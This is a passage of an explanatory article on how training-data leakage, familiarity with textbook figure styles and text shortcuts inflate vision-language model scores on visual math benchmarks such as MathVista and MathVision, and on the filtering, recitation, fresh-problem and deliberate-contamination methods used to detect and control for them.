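# Data leakage and familiarity effects in visual math benchmarks, and how to control for them

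## What visual math benchmarks are made of, and how a model can know them in advance

A visual math benchmark is a set of mathematics problems, each with a figure, that researchers use to measure how well an AI system reasons from images. The figures include geometry diagrams, function graphs, charts and puzzles. The systems tested are vision-language models (VLMs), which some papers call multimodal large language models. They take images and text as input and answer in text. Most of the well-known benchmarks are curated, meaning their builders assembled a fixed test from existing problems and figures in textbooks, exams, websites and older datasets. A model may therefore have trained on a problem long before being tested on it.

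### A typical problem

*Inter-GPS* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) introduced Geometry3K, a dataset of 3,002 multiple-choice geometry problems. The full text of one question is "Find the perimeter of parallelogram JKLM," and the options are 11.2, 22.4, 24 and 44.8. In the diagram, the bottom side ML is labeled 4 cm, the slanted side LK 7.2 cm, and a perpendicular from J to the bottom side 6 cm.

Opposite sides of a parallelogram are equal, so the perimeter is 2 × (7.2 + 4) = 22.4. The 6 is needed only for the area, 4 × 6 = 24, which is one of the wrong options. The question text contains no numbers, so to work out the answer rather than guess or recall it, a solver has to read three numbers off the picture, match each to the right segment, and know which two to use.

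Problems like this can be hard for people. On the Geometry3K test set, crowd workers with at least a high-school degree got 56.9% right, and graduates in science and engineering got 90.9%. Random guessing would give 25%.

### What current models score

Two widely used tests show how fast VLMs have improved. *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) collects 6,141 questions about many kinds of figure. GPT-4V, the best model at the time, answered 49.9% correctly, while human annotators answered 60.3% correctly. *Measuring Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning with MATH-Vision Dataset* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder test, usually called MathVision, with 3,040 problems from mathematics competitions. GPT-4V initially scored 23.98% on it and humans scored about 70%, according to Hugging Face's *MathVision bucket*.

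Both tests are now near their ceilings. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, ranks ByteDance's Seed2.1-Pro first on MathVista with 90.7% as of October 2026. On MathVision, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 led with 93.2% in May 2026, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus with 88.0%, according to LLM Stats' *MathVision* leaderboard. MathVista scores have nearly stopped rising. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 86.8% in April 2025, according to There's AI For That's *MathVista* page, so the top score rose about 4 points in the last eighteen months, compared with 37 in the eighteen months before.

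Some developers still report these tests. ByteDance included its MathVista result in the model card for Seed2.1, the document released with the model. OpenAI's practice is harder to judge because its entries near the top of AI Stats' dated list come from April and June 2025, while ByteDance's come from February 2026. Such a gap is expected once a test no longer separates the strongest models, but it does not prove that a company has stopped running the test. Academic groups still use both MathVista and MathVision. *H-OPD* (July 2026), a paper on training smaller models from several larger ones, evaluates on a 1,000-question subset of MathVista and a 304-question subset of MathVision. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathVista MINI* page, which holds 263 models' answers to the same MathVista subset, marks the test as not saturated, presumably because most of those models score well below the top.

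VLMs have become much better at mathematics in recent years, and the improvement should not be attributed to memorization alone. But we can't tell from a score alone how much of it is score inflation, the part that would vanish on unseen problems of equal difficulty. Inflation could arise from what models train on and where the tests come from.

### How a VLM is trained, and where test items can enter

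*Plane Geometry Problem Solving with Multi-modal Reasoning* (Cho, Qin and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that solve plane geometry problems and describes a design that many recent ones share. An image encoder turns the diagram into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its content. A small network called an adapter converts these into a form that a language model can process alongside the words of the question. The language model then writes a solution.

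Developers usually start from an encoder and a language model that someone else has trained. In the simplest recipe, they freeze the encoder and adjust only the adapter. General-purpose encoders do poorly on geometric diagrams, so many teams also train the encoder further on geometry. *A Survey of Deep Learning for Geometry Problem Solving* (Ma, Wang and Jin, 2025) describes the two stages that come next. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates worked answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), which typically follows SFT, it attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers.

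A test item can get in at every one of these points, though not always whole.

The encoder trains on images, often with captions, so it may see a textbook figure without its question. A team that freezes the encoder inherits the effects of whatever images its makers used. The language model trains on text, so it can see a question and its worked solution from a homework website without the picture. Large collections that mix text and images can include the complete page. SFT uses figures with questions and answers, the same material that makes up a benchmark, and Ma and colleagues list textbooks, exams and the Internet as sources. RL uses problems with known answers, and if a test item is among them, training pushes the model toward the answer that the test marks as correct.

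Outsiders can rarely check what a model saw in pre-training. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, call pre-training data web-scale and opaque, and note that many items in benchmarks of the MathVista generation come from exams, textbooks or widely available web pages. SFT data is easier to check because academic groups publish their training sets. Cho and colleagues trace the sources of three such sets. Geo170K uses Geometry3K and GeoQA+, a collection of exam problems. MAVIS-Instruct uses the same two sources plus synthetic figures, and MathV360K uses the same two plus two other geometry datasets, GEOS and UniGeo. The builders of all three sets used a language model or a VLM to write additional question-and-answer text from the source material, so one old figure may appear in training with several new questions.

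None of this is improper in itself. Datasets come with a training split for learning and a test split for scoring, and Cho and colleagues say that the makers of SFT data take their existing problems from training splits. Contamination arises when somebody else builds a new benchmark from the same dataset and includes problems from its training split. For example, a model can fairly train on a problem from GeoQA's training split before taking GeoQA's test, but that training contaminates its result on any new benchmark that reuses the problem.

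### Where the figures come from

Much of the field builds on three small collections. GEOS, from 2015, has 186 SAT-style plane geometry questions, according to the survey *Towards Geometry Problem Solving in the Large Model Era* (2025). Lu, Gong and colleagues collected Geometry3K from two high-school textbooks through online libraries. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) collected the 4,998 problems in *GeoQA* from Chinese middle-school exams on two education websites, where each problem already had a written explanation and topic tags. A crawl of those sites could collect each question together with its figure and solution.

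Later datasets took over these problems, in whole or in part:

| Dataset | Problems | Taken from older datasets | New material |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQA+ (2022) | 7,528 | GeoQA | Longer problems, up to 8 solution steps |
| UniGeo (2022) | 14,541 | 4,998 from GeoQA | 9,543 proof problems |
| PGPS9K (2023) | 9,022 | 2,891 from Geometry3K | 6,131 from five textbooks |
| FormalGeo-7K (2023) | 6,981 | Geometry3K, GeoQA, GeoQA+ | Online resources |
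| MathVista (2023) | 6,141 | 5,405 from 28 datasets, among them Geometry3K, GeoQA+, GEOS and UniGeo | 736 questions in three new sets |
| MathVerse (2024) | 2,612 | 750 from GeoQA, 507 from Geometry3K, 119 from GEOS | 1,236 from three study websites |
| MathVision (2024) | 3,040 | None | Competition problems |

PGPS9K includes 96% of Geometry3K. *A Multi-Modal Neural Geometric Solver with Textual Clauses Parsed from Diagram* (Zhang, Yin and Liu, 2023), which introduced PGPS9K, reports that these 2,891 problems use only 1,738 distinct diagrams. *PGDP5K* (2022), a paper on reading diagrams automatically, had already pointed out this repetition in Geometry3K. Unless problems are grouped by diagram before they are split, the same diagram can appear in both the training and test sets.

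Zhang, Yin and Liu also divide PGPS9K in two other ways. One reserves Geometry3K's 589 test problems for testing. The other splits each problem type 8 to 1 between training and testing, without treating Geometry3K problems separately. If those 589 problems are split in the same proportion, roughly 520 of them would be in the training set. Testing a model trained on "PGPS9K" on Geometry3K may therefore be fair or heavily contaminated, depending on which split was used, and that detail is easily lost when others reuse the data.

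Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced FormalGeo-7K in *FormalGeo*. They removed duplicates while merging its source datasets, which keeps a problem from appearing twice in FormalGeo-7K, but copies remain in the source datasets. *GeoFocus* (2026), a paper on a geometry-solving model, tests on Geometry3K, GeoQA and FormalGeo-7K as three benchmarks. It describes FormalGeo-7K as a collection from online resources and doesn't mention the source datasets. Treating success on all three as separate confirmations may therefore count some of the same problems more than once.

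To limit contamination, MathVista withholds the answers to 5,141 of its questions and publishes answers only for the other 1,000, a subset called testmini. This protection is weak because 88% of the questions come from older datasets, which are generally available with their answers. The four geometry sources are not independent either, since UniGeo includes the GeoQA problems and GeoQA+ is an enlarged GeoQA. Much of the reporting also relies on testmini, whose answers are public. LLM Stats ranks models on it separately on its *MathVista-Mini* board, which Kimi K2.5 led in June 2026 with 90.1%.

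*MathVerse* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) was designed to test whether models use the diagram, so annotators rewrote every problem in six versions with different amounts of text. Most of the plane geometry problems (1,376 of 1,746, or 79%) still come from earlier benchmarks. The solid geometry and function problems are all new to benchmarks, though they too come from public study websites.

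Cho and colleagues write that manually collected benchmarks "frequently reuse diagrams from popular PGPS datasets" (PGPS stands for plane geometry problem solving), and that this introduces leakage. They grade eleven benchmarks on whether the diagrams are realistic, whether the benchmark avoids leakage, and whether the questions need both diagram and text. Six of the eleven fail on leakage, including MathVista and MathVerse, and none passes on all three criteria.

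These grades rest mainly on how a benchmark was put together, so a failing grade does not show how many items a particular model trained on or how many points it gained. MathVision passes and avoids the recycled geometry datasets, but competition problems also circulate on the web with solutions. "No leakage" here is best read as "no known reuse of the standard datasets", which does not cover exposure during pre-training.

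### Five ways to gain points

Parallelogram JKLM helps to separate five things that can raise a score and that people often lump together.

In the simplest case, a model has trained on the exact item, with the figure, the question and the answer 22.4, and can give the answer from memory. A model may also have trained on the image alone, or on the image with a different question, such as one about the area. It then has practice in matching 7.2 to the slanted side of this figure, even without having trained on the perimeter question. SFT sets that put new questions to old figures create many such cases, and so does *FormalGeo*, which expanded 6,981 problems to 133,818 by using intermediate solution steps as new goals. Or a model may have trained on the text alone. The question about JKLM would help little by itself, but a web page with the line "2(7.2 + 4) = 22.4" under it would make the diagram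 unnecessary.

Leakage, also called contamination, is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in the training data. It includes exposure to only the image or only the text of a problem, because each is part of the test item. It also includes exposure to a copy of the whole problem with new letters at the corners, since the old answer is still correct.

Now suppose that the model never trained on this problem in any form, but did train on thousands of textbook parallelograms, lettered in order around the corners, leaning to one side, with the height drawn inside. It may read JKLM more reliably than it would read the same shape standing on a corner and drawn in an unusual style. This is a familiarity effect, meaning higher accuracy on figures whose style or configuration resembles the training data, even if the exact item was never part of it. A search for duplicates would not detect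 it. Familiarity is less serious than leakage, since students benefit from it too, and a model that handles textbook figures well has learned a real skill. But its score on those figures does not measure how well it reads diagrams in general.

The fifth case, a text shortcut, needs no earlier exposure. A text shortcut is information in the question or the answer options that lets a model answer without the diagram. If the question had read "Find the perimeter of parallelogram JKLM, where LK = 7.2 and ML = 4", any model that knows the formula could have answered it without the picture. The actual options for JKLM already contain a faint shortcut. Because 22.4 is twice 11.2 and half of 44.8, a guesser might suspect that the test writer made wrong answers by halving and doubling the right one.

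A text shortcut is a property of the problem rather than of the model's history, so it is distinct from leakage and familiarity and would work just as well on a new problem. Text shortcuts are much more common in some sources than in others. *Inter-GPS* (Lu et al.) reports that 80.5% of GEOS problems can be solved without the diagram, compared with less than 1% in Geometry3K. MathVista and MathVerse each include problems from both datasets.

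The distinction between a near copy and a merely familiar figure is less sharp than these definitions suggest, and researchers do not always make it. Discussing training sets, Cho and colleagues use "leakage" to include training data that reuse the same *types* of diagram that appear in a benchmark, which covers much of what is called familiarity here. The narrower usage is worth keeping because the remedies differ. Writing a new problem in the old textbook style rules out leakage but does not reduce familiarity. Redrawing the diagram for an old problem, as the MATHLENS benchmark does, changes the look of the figure but leaves any leaked text in place. Neither method removes a text shortcut, which requires taking the information out of the question.

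## Finding test items in training data, and testing on items published later

The most direct evidence about leakage comes from searching a model's training data for copies of test items, which outside researchers can do only when the data are public. Otherwise, they can test the model on problems published after its release. Those problems may be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes a change in score difficult to interpret.

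### MathVista questions in common training sets

*Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues at Hugging Face, 2024) compares MathVista with the datasets that academic groups often use for supervised fine-tuning. At least 6.6% of MathVista's questions use an image from the training split of one of those datasets, and for 2.2%, both the image and the question have an identical or very similar match.

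MathVista takes questions from the validation and test splits of older datasets, but developers who train only on the training splits can still include its images. A diagram that serves several questions, as many in Geometry3K do, can appear in more than one split. The same picture can also appear in two datasets that divide their problems differently.

Laurençon and colleagues also point out that at least 6.1% of the test questions are versions of "What is the age gap between these two people in the image?" The math is a single subtraction, and the hard part is recognizing both people and knowing when they were born. KVQA, a dataset of questions about well-known people in photographs, has many such questions, so a model trained on it has an advantage on MathVista even when the photograph is new to the model.

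These figures are all minimums and cover only fine-tuning data. Pre-training collections are far larger. LAION, a public one, has five billion images.

### How many points a leaked share can add

Suppose that a share *c* of a test's items leaked. Let *a* be the accuracy that the model would have reached on those items without the leak, and *r* the accuracy that it reaches with the leak. Then

inflation = *c* × (*r* − *a*).

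In MathVista, 2.2% of questions have a match in both image and question. If a model that would otherwise get 70% of these right recalls all their answers, its score rises by 0.022 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.0066, or 0.66 percentage points. This is the most those items could add for such a model, and it is less than the standard error of a 70% result on 1,000 questions, which is about 1.4 points. For a model with 90% accuracy without the leak, the same items could add at most 0.22 points.

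By the same formula, for leakage alone to explain the rise in MathVista scores from GPT-4V's 49.9% to o3's 86.8%, 74% of the questions would have had to leak, and o3 would have had to recall every one (0.369 ÷ 0.501). The Hugging Face team found nothing close to that much leakage. Their search does not rule it out for pre-training data, but o3 also averaged 87.6% on four text-based competitions from early 2025, where having memorized MathVista would not have helped.

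Familiarity may matter more than exact copies because it can affect a much larger share of the test. If, hypothetically, 60% of a test's figures resembled training figures and this raised accuracy on those items by 5 points, the score would rise by 3 points, more than four times the 0.66 above. An effect of similar size shows up on VQAv2, a general test with questions about photographs. MM1-3B-Chat, a small model whose fine-tuning data included some of VQAv2, scored 82.0, while the much larger GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0 Ultra scored 77.2 and 77.8. Laurençon and colleagues attribute the gap to VQAv2 favoring answers of one or two words, a style that a model can learn from the training split without training on any test item.

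### Filtering by image and by text

Developers who control their training data can remove test items before training. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI, 2026) describes a filter for this in unusual detail. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, wanted to remove overlap between 62 evaluations, including MathVista, and about ten million image-and-text examples from the open collection MAmmoTH-VL.

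The filter removes a training example only if both its image and its text match a test item. The team argues that matching images alone would remove too much, because datasets often attach new questions to old images, and they regard those as legitimate training material. Matching text alone would also remove too much, because a question such as "What is the title of this chart?" accompanies thousands of unrelated charts.

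The image stage uses DINOv2, a vision model, to turn each picture into a vector (a list of numbers). It then compares each training image with the test images by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Examples that score at least 0.95 go on to the text stage.

There the software joins the question and answer of each test item into one text, puts it in lower case and cuts it into overlapping runs of four words, or three words if the text has fewer than ten. It then computes

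containment = runs of the test item that also occur in the training example ÷ all runs of the test item.

The software removes any training example that scores 0.8 or above. The score is the share of the test item's text that appears in the training example. Training examples often contain a test question within a long worked solution, and dividing by the length of the training text would make such a copy look like a poor match. Joining the question and answer produces sequences of text that span both, which are much more specific than a stock question. The software also compares the text with every test item, not only the one with the closest image, because several test questions can share a picture.

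The parallelogram problem from Geometry3K shows how this works. "Find the perimeter of parallelogram JKLM", followed by the answer 22.4, has seven words and so five runs of three. Leaving aside the answer options and punctuation, these are the results for four possible training examples that all include the original figure:

| Text of the training example | Shared runs | Containment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
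| The same question, then 22.4 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | Remove |
| The same question, then a worked solution ending in 22.4 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | Remove |
| "Find the area of parallelogram JKLM", then 24 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | Keep |
| "What is the perimeter of JKLM", then 22.4 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | Keep |

The last example is a real leak because the figure, task and answer are the same, but the new wording keeps it from being flagged at the default threshold. Such rewording is common in geometry data. Geo170K has 177,457 question-and-answer pairs on 9,067 images, or about 20 per image.

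The team adjusted the thresholds for particular benchmarks. They tried text thresholds between 0.4 and 1.0 and had a language model check samples of the flagged pairs. For benchmarks with almost no usable text, they compared only the images and required a similarity of at least 0.995.

The filter removed 0.19% of the training examples in total. About 0.064% of the training examples matched MathVista questions, second only to the 0.071% that matched VQAv2. These percentages cannot be used as *c* in the inflation formula, because they are shares of the training data and *c* is the share of the *test* that leaked. If the corpus had ten million examples, 0.064% would be 6,400 examples, which might match thousands of different MathVista questions or a few dozen questions many times over.

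DatologyAI's team keeps a benchmark image in the training data if it comes with a new question, while Laurençon and colleagues advise researchers to leave every benchmark image out of their fine-tuning data. The stricter rule seems better for visual mathematics, because training on a question about the area of JKLM also gives a model practice in reading the figure for the perimeter question. Neither rule helps when someone later builds a benchmark from images already in the training set.

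The filter also does not cover the data used to train the components the team started with. Their models are built on Qwen3, a language model that Alibaba had already trained, and *20/20 Vision Language Models* acknowledges that Qwen3 may have memorized test questions during pre-training. The same concern applies to SigLIP2, the ready-made image encoder. This has little effect on the team's main comparison, which is between models that share these components and differ only in the data added afterward. It matters more when they compare their models with outside ones such as Qwen3-VL, whose training data they could not filter.

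### Checking whether models can recite a test

When a company keeps its training data secret, researchers can still check whether its model reproduces the text of a test. Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *GeoLaux* for their benchmark of 2,186 plane geometry problems, collected from two years of Chinese high-school entrance exams. The exam papers are public and come with official solutions.

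The team picked 150 problems at random and gave each model three prompts per problem. They treated each Chinese character as a separate unit, looked for matching runs of ten characters, and then compared the outputs with the reference solutions using ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and relates its length to the length of the texts. Identical texts score 100%. The averages for the six models reported ranged from 0.01% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.13% for o1, and the team concludes that the models had not trained on the dataset.

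These values are strangely low, since two people who solve the same geometry problem independently will use many of the same characters, if only for the names of points and angles. An average so close to zero presumably comes from the ten-character matching, which would count only long verbatim passages. If so, the test rules out little more than word-for-word recitation.

A model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Each training example changes the model slightly, and training on a problem a few times may make the right answer or the right first step more likely long before the model can reproduce a whole solution. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer, so a model may learn the answer to a test problem without training on the reference solution. A model may also have trained on a translation, a paraphrase, or the figure alone, so there would be no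 matching text to recite.

In a more informative check, Fu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro change the numbers in 159 of the shorter calculation problems, then verified the results by hand. In one problem, a diameter AB crosses a chord at E, with AE = 5 and BE = 1, and the answer is 3 + √2. In the new version, both lengths double and the answer becomes 6 + 2√2. A model that had memorized the original answer would probably still give 3 + √2.

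The five models almost never repeated the original answer. GPT-4.1 did so most often, in 2.5% of cases, or about four problems. Accuracy changed little for most of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 97.6% on problems with one to four steps and fell from 95.4% to 94.4% on those with five to eight. Claude 4.5 with extended thinking fell from 89.7% to 85.4% on problems with one to four steps, but it gave the original answer only about twice, so recall explains little of that drop.

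This is good evidence that these models, most of which date from 2025, had not memorized the answers. It is weaker evidence that they had not memorized the methods, because the geometry is the same in both versions and a model that had learned the official solution could repeat its steps with the new numbers.

### Problems newer than the model

A model cannot have trained on problems written after its training ended, so *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competitions soon after the organizers release the problems. This public benchmark puts a warning sign next to any model released after the competition. Its first round covered 30 models and 149 problems from five competitions held in 2025. The paper also reports strong signs of contamination in the 2024 edition of the AIME, an American qualifying contest whose problems had been online for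 about a year.

Math Kangaroo, a yearly multiple-choice contest for schoolchildren, is an obvious source of new problems with figures, since some of its questions depend on a picture. MathArena first left it out because models already scored near the maximum, but later used the 2025 contest to test visual reasoning. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that MathArena has since retired it along with its other competition benchmarks, citing saturation and contamination. The contest therefore served as a fresh visual test for less than two years. MathArena's three active benchmarks use recent research papers and pose their questions in text.

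*MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for new material. It tests general visual skills rather than mathematics, but the method could carry over. The software looks for recent images online, limiting keyword searches to images uploaded within the past year. It then writes a multiple-choice question about each image and a plan for solving it. Separate vision tools carry out the plan, and a language model without access to the image works out an answer from their results. The software keeps the question only if this answer matches the one written with the question.

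The first update produced about 5,900 questions. An update takes one to two hours and costs about $30. In hand-checked samples, 96.06% of the answers were correct, so even a perfect model would lose about 4 points. Across six open models, average scores on the old and new tests correlated at 0.89. To check for memorization, Liu and colleagues also measured how much more confident one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was on original questions than on paraphrases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.0118 on the old test and 0.0060 on the new one. They treat this as a rough indicator that mainly detects memorized text and would not detect a memorized image.

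### What dates can and cannot guarantee

MathArena goes by models' release dates because outsiders rarely know when a model's training data end. Even when a developer states a cutoff date for pre-training, the data for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may be more recent. A model that was public before a contest cannot have trained on the contest's problems, unless the company later updated the model under the same name. The rule is cautious, since a model released after the contest may not have trained on the problems either.

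An upload date is weaker evidence than a contest date that an item is new to a model. The one-year limit in MMBench-Live is counted back from the day of the search, not from the end of any model's training, so a model released later could have trained on the same images. Upload dates are even less reliable for mathematics, because a geometry diagram uploaded this year may be a scan from a decades-old textbook, whereas a newly uploaded photograph was often taken recently. A live benchmark of diagrams would therefore need the date each problem was first published.

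Leakage can also occur during the test, because many models now use search tools and the answers to MathArena's questions are in public papers. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore give models a computer with mathematical software but no internet connection.

### When the new test is harder or easier

If a model scores 80% on last year's problems and 74% on this year's, the 6-point drop might come from leakage in the old set or from greater difficulty in the new one. A second model can help to separate the two. Suppose that model B came out before both sets of problems, so that neither can have leaked to it, while model A came out between them. Then

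estimated inflation = (A's old score − A's new score) − (B's old score − B's new score).

If B also drops by 4 points, only 2 points of A's 6-point drop remain to be explained. This calculation assumes that a harder set of problems lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is often untrue. For example, on MathArena's ArXivMath benchmark, which tests models on problems from new research papers, GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell by 1.1 points between the September and October 2026 editions, while Gemini 4 Argon's fell by 4.7 and Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 18.5.

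Much of this may be chance. The August, September and October editions have 157 questions in total, about 52 each. Balunović and colleagues compute the variance of a score as *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, where *p* is the accuracy and *N* the number of questions. At 65% accuracy and 52 questions, the standard error is 6.6 points for one edition and more than 9 for the difference between two. If a difference has to be at least twice its standard error, detecting 3 points of inflation in a model near 70% would take roughly 1,870 questions in each edition, and few competitions publish that many in decades.

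The way a test is made can also change the results. Liu and colleagues built a second version of MMBench-Live, using Alibaba's Qwen models instead of OpenAI's in several parts of the process. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 80.4% on the original version and 82.5% on the second, while the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 83.1% to 80.0%. The two models' ranking reversed, although both versions used recent images. Someone who compared only one version with an old benchmark could easily have mistaken the difference for a sign of leakage.

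Dekoninck and colleagues nevertheless report that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always consistent. They publish a new edition of ArXivMath every month and retire each one after three months, so a leaked question has little time to affect the results. Their finding supports frequent replacement as a way to keep leakage low, but it does not show that older, fixed benchmarks are free of leakage. The editions are also too small to reveal score inflation of a point or two.

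### Withheld tests

Benchmark creators can also keep items out of training data by never publishing them. MathVista publishes its questions but withholds the answers to most of them. FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, two difficult tests that consist mostly of text, keep questions private as well as answers.

Balunović and colleagues object that outsiders cannot check results on a private test, and that its owners may give some companies access and refuse others. Such a test is also expensive to write. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, offered $500,000 in prizes for questions. To test a model that runs on a company's servers, an evaluator also has to send the questions to that company and trust it not to train on them. A developer that repeatedly tests versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best is fitting the model to the test, even if nobody on its staff has read the questions.

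A public test that changes often may offer most of the protection of a private one. Dekoninck and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between 28 models' scores on ArXivMath and their scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The two tests rank the models in nearly the same order, but a correlation would not reveal inflation that raised every model's score by the same amount.

### New problems of an old type

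Using recent or secret test items does not remove familiarity. Exam boards write new questions every year, but they work from the same syllabus and draw figures in a similar style. The circle problem in GeoLaux, with its diameter, chord and 45-degree angle, is standard school material, and a model may have trained on hundreds like it before that exam took place.

Of the 57 questions in ArXivMath's August 2026 edition, 25 came from papers that settled an open question, so their answers had not been in print before. School geometry has no similar supply of open questions, so a benchmark of diagrams has to be new in its figures or in how it combines familiar facts.

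Keeping a new test comparable with an old one can make familiarity more likely. The software behind MMBench-Live identifies visual patterns that recur in the original benchmark, such as the use of maps in questions about direction, and looks for new images that share them. This helps researchers compare scores over time, but any advantage a model had from familiarity with those patterns carries over to the new test. Liu and colleagues accept that updates cannot fully remove the memorization of common objects, scenes and styles.

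An experiment in *Beyond Benchmarks* gives some idea of how much a model can gain from practicing a type of question. Dekoninck and colleagues applied their question-writing process to older papers and collected almost 6,000 questions. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, on a larger model's answers to these questions. On questions from April and May 2026, its accuracy rose by 2.8 points on ArXivMath. On a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv, a test of whether models recognize false mathematical claims, it rose by 10.6 points. Part of the gain is probably real mathematical skill learned from the larger model's answers, and testing on newer questions doesn't separate that part from familiarity with the format.

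## Contaminating models on purpose to see which detection methods work

When training data are private, outsiders have to infer leakage from a model's behavior, such as accuracy that falls when a problem is changed or unusual confidence in a benchmark's exact wording. Both can occur without leakage, since the change may have made the problem harder and the wording may be common. To measure how often a detection method is right, researchers have to try it on models whose exposure to the benchmark they already know.

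*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026), an audit of medical VLMs, shows what can happen without such a check. The team ran four detectors on SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans. One detector measures the probability a model assigns to the least expected words of each answer, compared with other models. It flagged about 24% of the questions for both CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision. Another detector showed that the same 25 questions were easiest for both models, which looked like a sign of shared training data. The team then added BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented medical training. Both detectors gave nearly the same results for BLIP-2, so the team withdrew its first interpretation.

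### Training two models on the test

In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Park, Cai and colleagues contaminated two open VLMs on purpose, then compared a new detection method with six existing ones. The models were LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, each with about seven billion parameters. They used two multiple-choice benchmarks whose builders chose questions that require the image. MMStar has 1,500 questions selected from older benchmarks, and RealWorldQA has 765 questions about real scenes such as roads.

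The team trained each model directly on the test questions and answers for one, two or three epochs (passes through the data). Some runs updated all of the model's weights or only certain parts, such as the language model. Others used LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights. The paper defines the degree of contamination of a test item as

degree = copies of the item in the training data × number of epochs.

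When the training data contains one copy of each item, the degree is the number of epochs. The definition counts only identical items. If a model trains twenty times on the figure of parallelogram JKLM with a question about its area, the degree for a question about the same figure's perimeter is still zero. The definition therefore excludes most of the reworded questions and reused figures in geometry training sets.

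Park and colleagues set three requirements for a detector:

- **Practicality:** it works through ordinary queries, without a clean version of the model or knowledge of its training data.
- **Reliability:** it detects contamination whichever way the model was fine-tuned.
- **Consistency:** its signal grows with the degree of contamination.

None of these puts a limit on false alarms, which matter just as much when the result may be a public accusation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends that an audit record a detector's calibration set and an analysis of its false positives.

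### Editing the image so that another option is correct

The new method changes the picture but keeps the question and options. For example, one RealWorldQA item shows a road sign and asks for the speed limit. The options are 25, 35 and 45, and the correct answer is 35. The software picks another option at random, here 45, and GPT-4o writes a detailed caption for an image in which 45 would be correct. An image generator then draws the new picture from this caption and the outlines of the original, which keep the layout similar. Finally, a person discards any item that no longer has one clear answer.

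About a third of MMStar and 440 of the 765 RealWorldQA items remained after this process. The team flags a model if its accuracy is lower on the edited items than on the originals. They reason that the edited items are no harder, so a model that can read the image should do at least as well on them. A model that memorized "35" may give the old answer.

These are the main results for MMStar, in percent. The last two columns show two of the older methods.

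| Model | Original items | Edited images | Option rotation | Choice confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, clean | 37.8 | 69.3 | 26.1 | 71.9 |
| LLaVA, 3 epochs, LoRA | 54.3 | 38.2 | 55.6 | 69.1 |
| LLaVA, 3 epochs, standard fine-tuning | 50.7 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-VL, clean | 62.0 | 78.2 | 56.0 | 94.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, 3 epochs, LoRA | 96.0 | 63.6 | 55.8 | 93.1 |
| Qwen2-VL, 3 epochs, language model only | 99.0 | 56.0 | 92.7 | 97.8 |

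Clean Qwen2-VL gained 16 points on the edited images, while the contaminated version, whose language model was trained for three epochs, lost 43. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because the paper's appendix lists the same numbers for Qwen2-VL models trained on a mixture of six benchmarks. For the model trained on MMStar alone, it gives 97.2% and 49.1%, a drop of 48 points.

The method flagged all 48 contaminated models, which covered every combination of both base models, both tests, four ways of fine-tuning and three lengths of training. It also worked when the team trained on paraphrased questions, used a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, or replaced the generated images with pairs of contrasting real photographs. The drop usually grew with more training, but for Qwen2-VL with all weights trained on RealWorldQA, it was 35.7 points after one epoch, 32.3 after two and 47.1 after three.

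The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Clean Qwen2-VL gained only 0.9 points on the edited RealWorldQA items, or four questions out of 440. If the two scores are treated as independent, their difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so another clean model could easily score lower on the edited items by chance. None of the four other models tested did, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the team had to assume that these models were clean, which is what a detector is meant to determine.

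The experiment also lacks a useful control. The clean models had no extra fine-tuning, while the contaminated ones were trained for up to three epochs on a small dataset. Such training can damage a model's general ability, which alone might lower its accuracy on edited images. A copy trained for the same length of time on unrelated questions would show how much of the drop comes from memorizing the test.

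### Where the older methods failed

Option rotation, also called CircularEval, repeats each question with the options in different positions and gives the model credit only if it answers every version correctly. A model that memorized "B" should fail when the right answer moves to C. Uncontaminated models also lose points, so an evaluator needs to test one to know how large a drop is normal.

Clean Qwen2-VL lost 6.1 points under rotation. The version with two epochs of training on its language model lost the same amount, even though its ordinary score had risen to 98.0%. It had apparently learned the content of the answers, which rotation doesn't change. LLaVA with three epochs of LoRA training scored 1.2 points higher under rotation than without it. This should be impossible if the original order is one of the rotations, so the two scores may come from different runs.

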